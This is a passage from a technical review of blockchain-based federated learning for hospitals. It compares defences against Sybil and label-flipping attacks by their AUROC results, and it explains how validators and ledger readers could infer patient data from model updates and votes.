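|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum worked while the false hospitals were a minority but failed when they made up half of the participants. FoolsGold withstood both attacks because the false hospitals all pursued the same goal and sent similar updates. When Tertulino and colleagues instead had five false hospitals send random, dissimilar updates, FoolsGold misclassified the honest hospitals as Sybils and its AUROC fell to 0.464. An attacker who knows which of these defences is in use can therefore choose an attack that defeats it.

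The identity check rejected all 15,785 submissions from false hospitals, as expected, because the contract refuses every account without a credential, whatever the update contains. When the two largest real hospitals reversed their labels, the AUROC fell to 0.411 with the identity check and plain averaging, but stayed at 0.893 with the identity check and the median. The identity check ensures that most participants are real hospitals, and the median can then tolerate a dishonest minority.

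None of these attacks planted a backdoor, and the hospitals did not vote on each other's updates. The same check could keep false identities out of a validation committee, but it would not ensure that a real hospital votes honestly or has the right data.

Verified identity requires trust in the issuer instead. A careless or corrupt licensing board could give credentials to hospitals that do not exist. The ledger would at least record this, so other members could discover it. Tertulino and colleagues concede that ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well and cost almost nothing. At the prices they assume, recording a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network and 14 cents on Arbitrum, a network built on top of it. The ledger is useful when the hospitals do not trust the aggregator's operator to enforce the rule and keep honest logs.

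The proof also assumes that the aggregator follows the protocol. The ledger shows which updates the contract admitted but does not prove that the aggregator averaged exactly those updates.

### What validators and ledger readers can learn

A validator that sees an individual update may be able to infer something about the data behind it. The simplest case is a model that has taken one training step on a single patient's record. Suppose the record consists of two numbers, 0.2 and 0.9, and a neuron in the first layer multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant $b$. If $\delta$ measures how strongly the error depends on the neuron's output and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the parameters by

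$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\delta.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the weights change by −0.01 and −0.045 and the constant by −0.05. A validator can divide the weight changes by the constant's change to get 0.2 and 0.9, the patient's exact record, without knowing $\eta$ or $\delta$.

Real updates combine many records and many steps, so this division no longer recovers a single record. An attacker must instead search for data that would produce a similar update, and may recover only an approximation. The risk depends on how many records each update combines and how many updates the attacker sees.

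CrowdGuard hides the models in enclaves. Among the other protocols, BaFFLe reveals the least, because its validators receive only aggregated models. Collusion can weaken this protection. For example, nine of ten contributors can together subtract their own updates from the total and recover the tenth.

PoCQ shows each validator about five updates per round. This limits what a node learns in one round, but the assignments change. In a network of 20 nodes with random assignments, a curious node would receive at least one update from about 95 per cent of the others within ten rounds.

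Gossip exposes more, because a node in the 15-node network is ready to average only when it holds at least 11 confirmed models, including its own. A round normally ends once at least 11 nodes are ready, and each of them has by then seen models from at least ten others. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that model updates can leak sensitive information, but their protocol does not hide the models from the nodes that pass them on. Keeping the models off the ledger reduces traffic but does not prevent this exposure.

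What ledger readers can learn depends on what the system records. Preuveneers and colleagues' ledger records whole updates, so anyone with access can study them just as a validator can. The participants also cannot withdraw an old update if somebody later invents a better way to extract data from it. Tertulino and colleagues avoid both problems by recording only a hash. PoCQ records a hash and the sizes of four parts of the update. Those four numbers are far too few to reconstruct a patient's record, but they do show how strongly a hospital's data changed the model.

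Votes and scores can also reveal information about the validator's own data. Suppose an attacker alters a normal model so that it misses every case of one rare disease. If a committee member's accuracy drops from 81 per cent with the normal model to 78 per cent with the altered one, at least 3 per cent of that member's test images show the disease. A vote to accept or reject reveals less, though an attacker could learn more by submitting several such models and watching when the vote changes.
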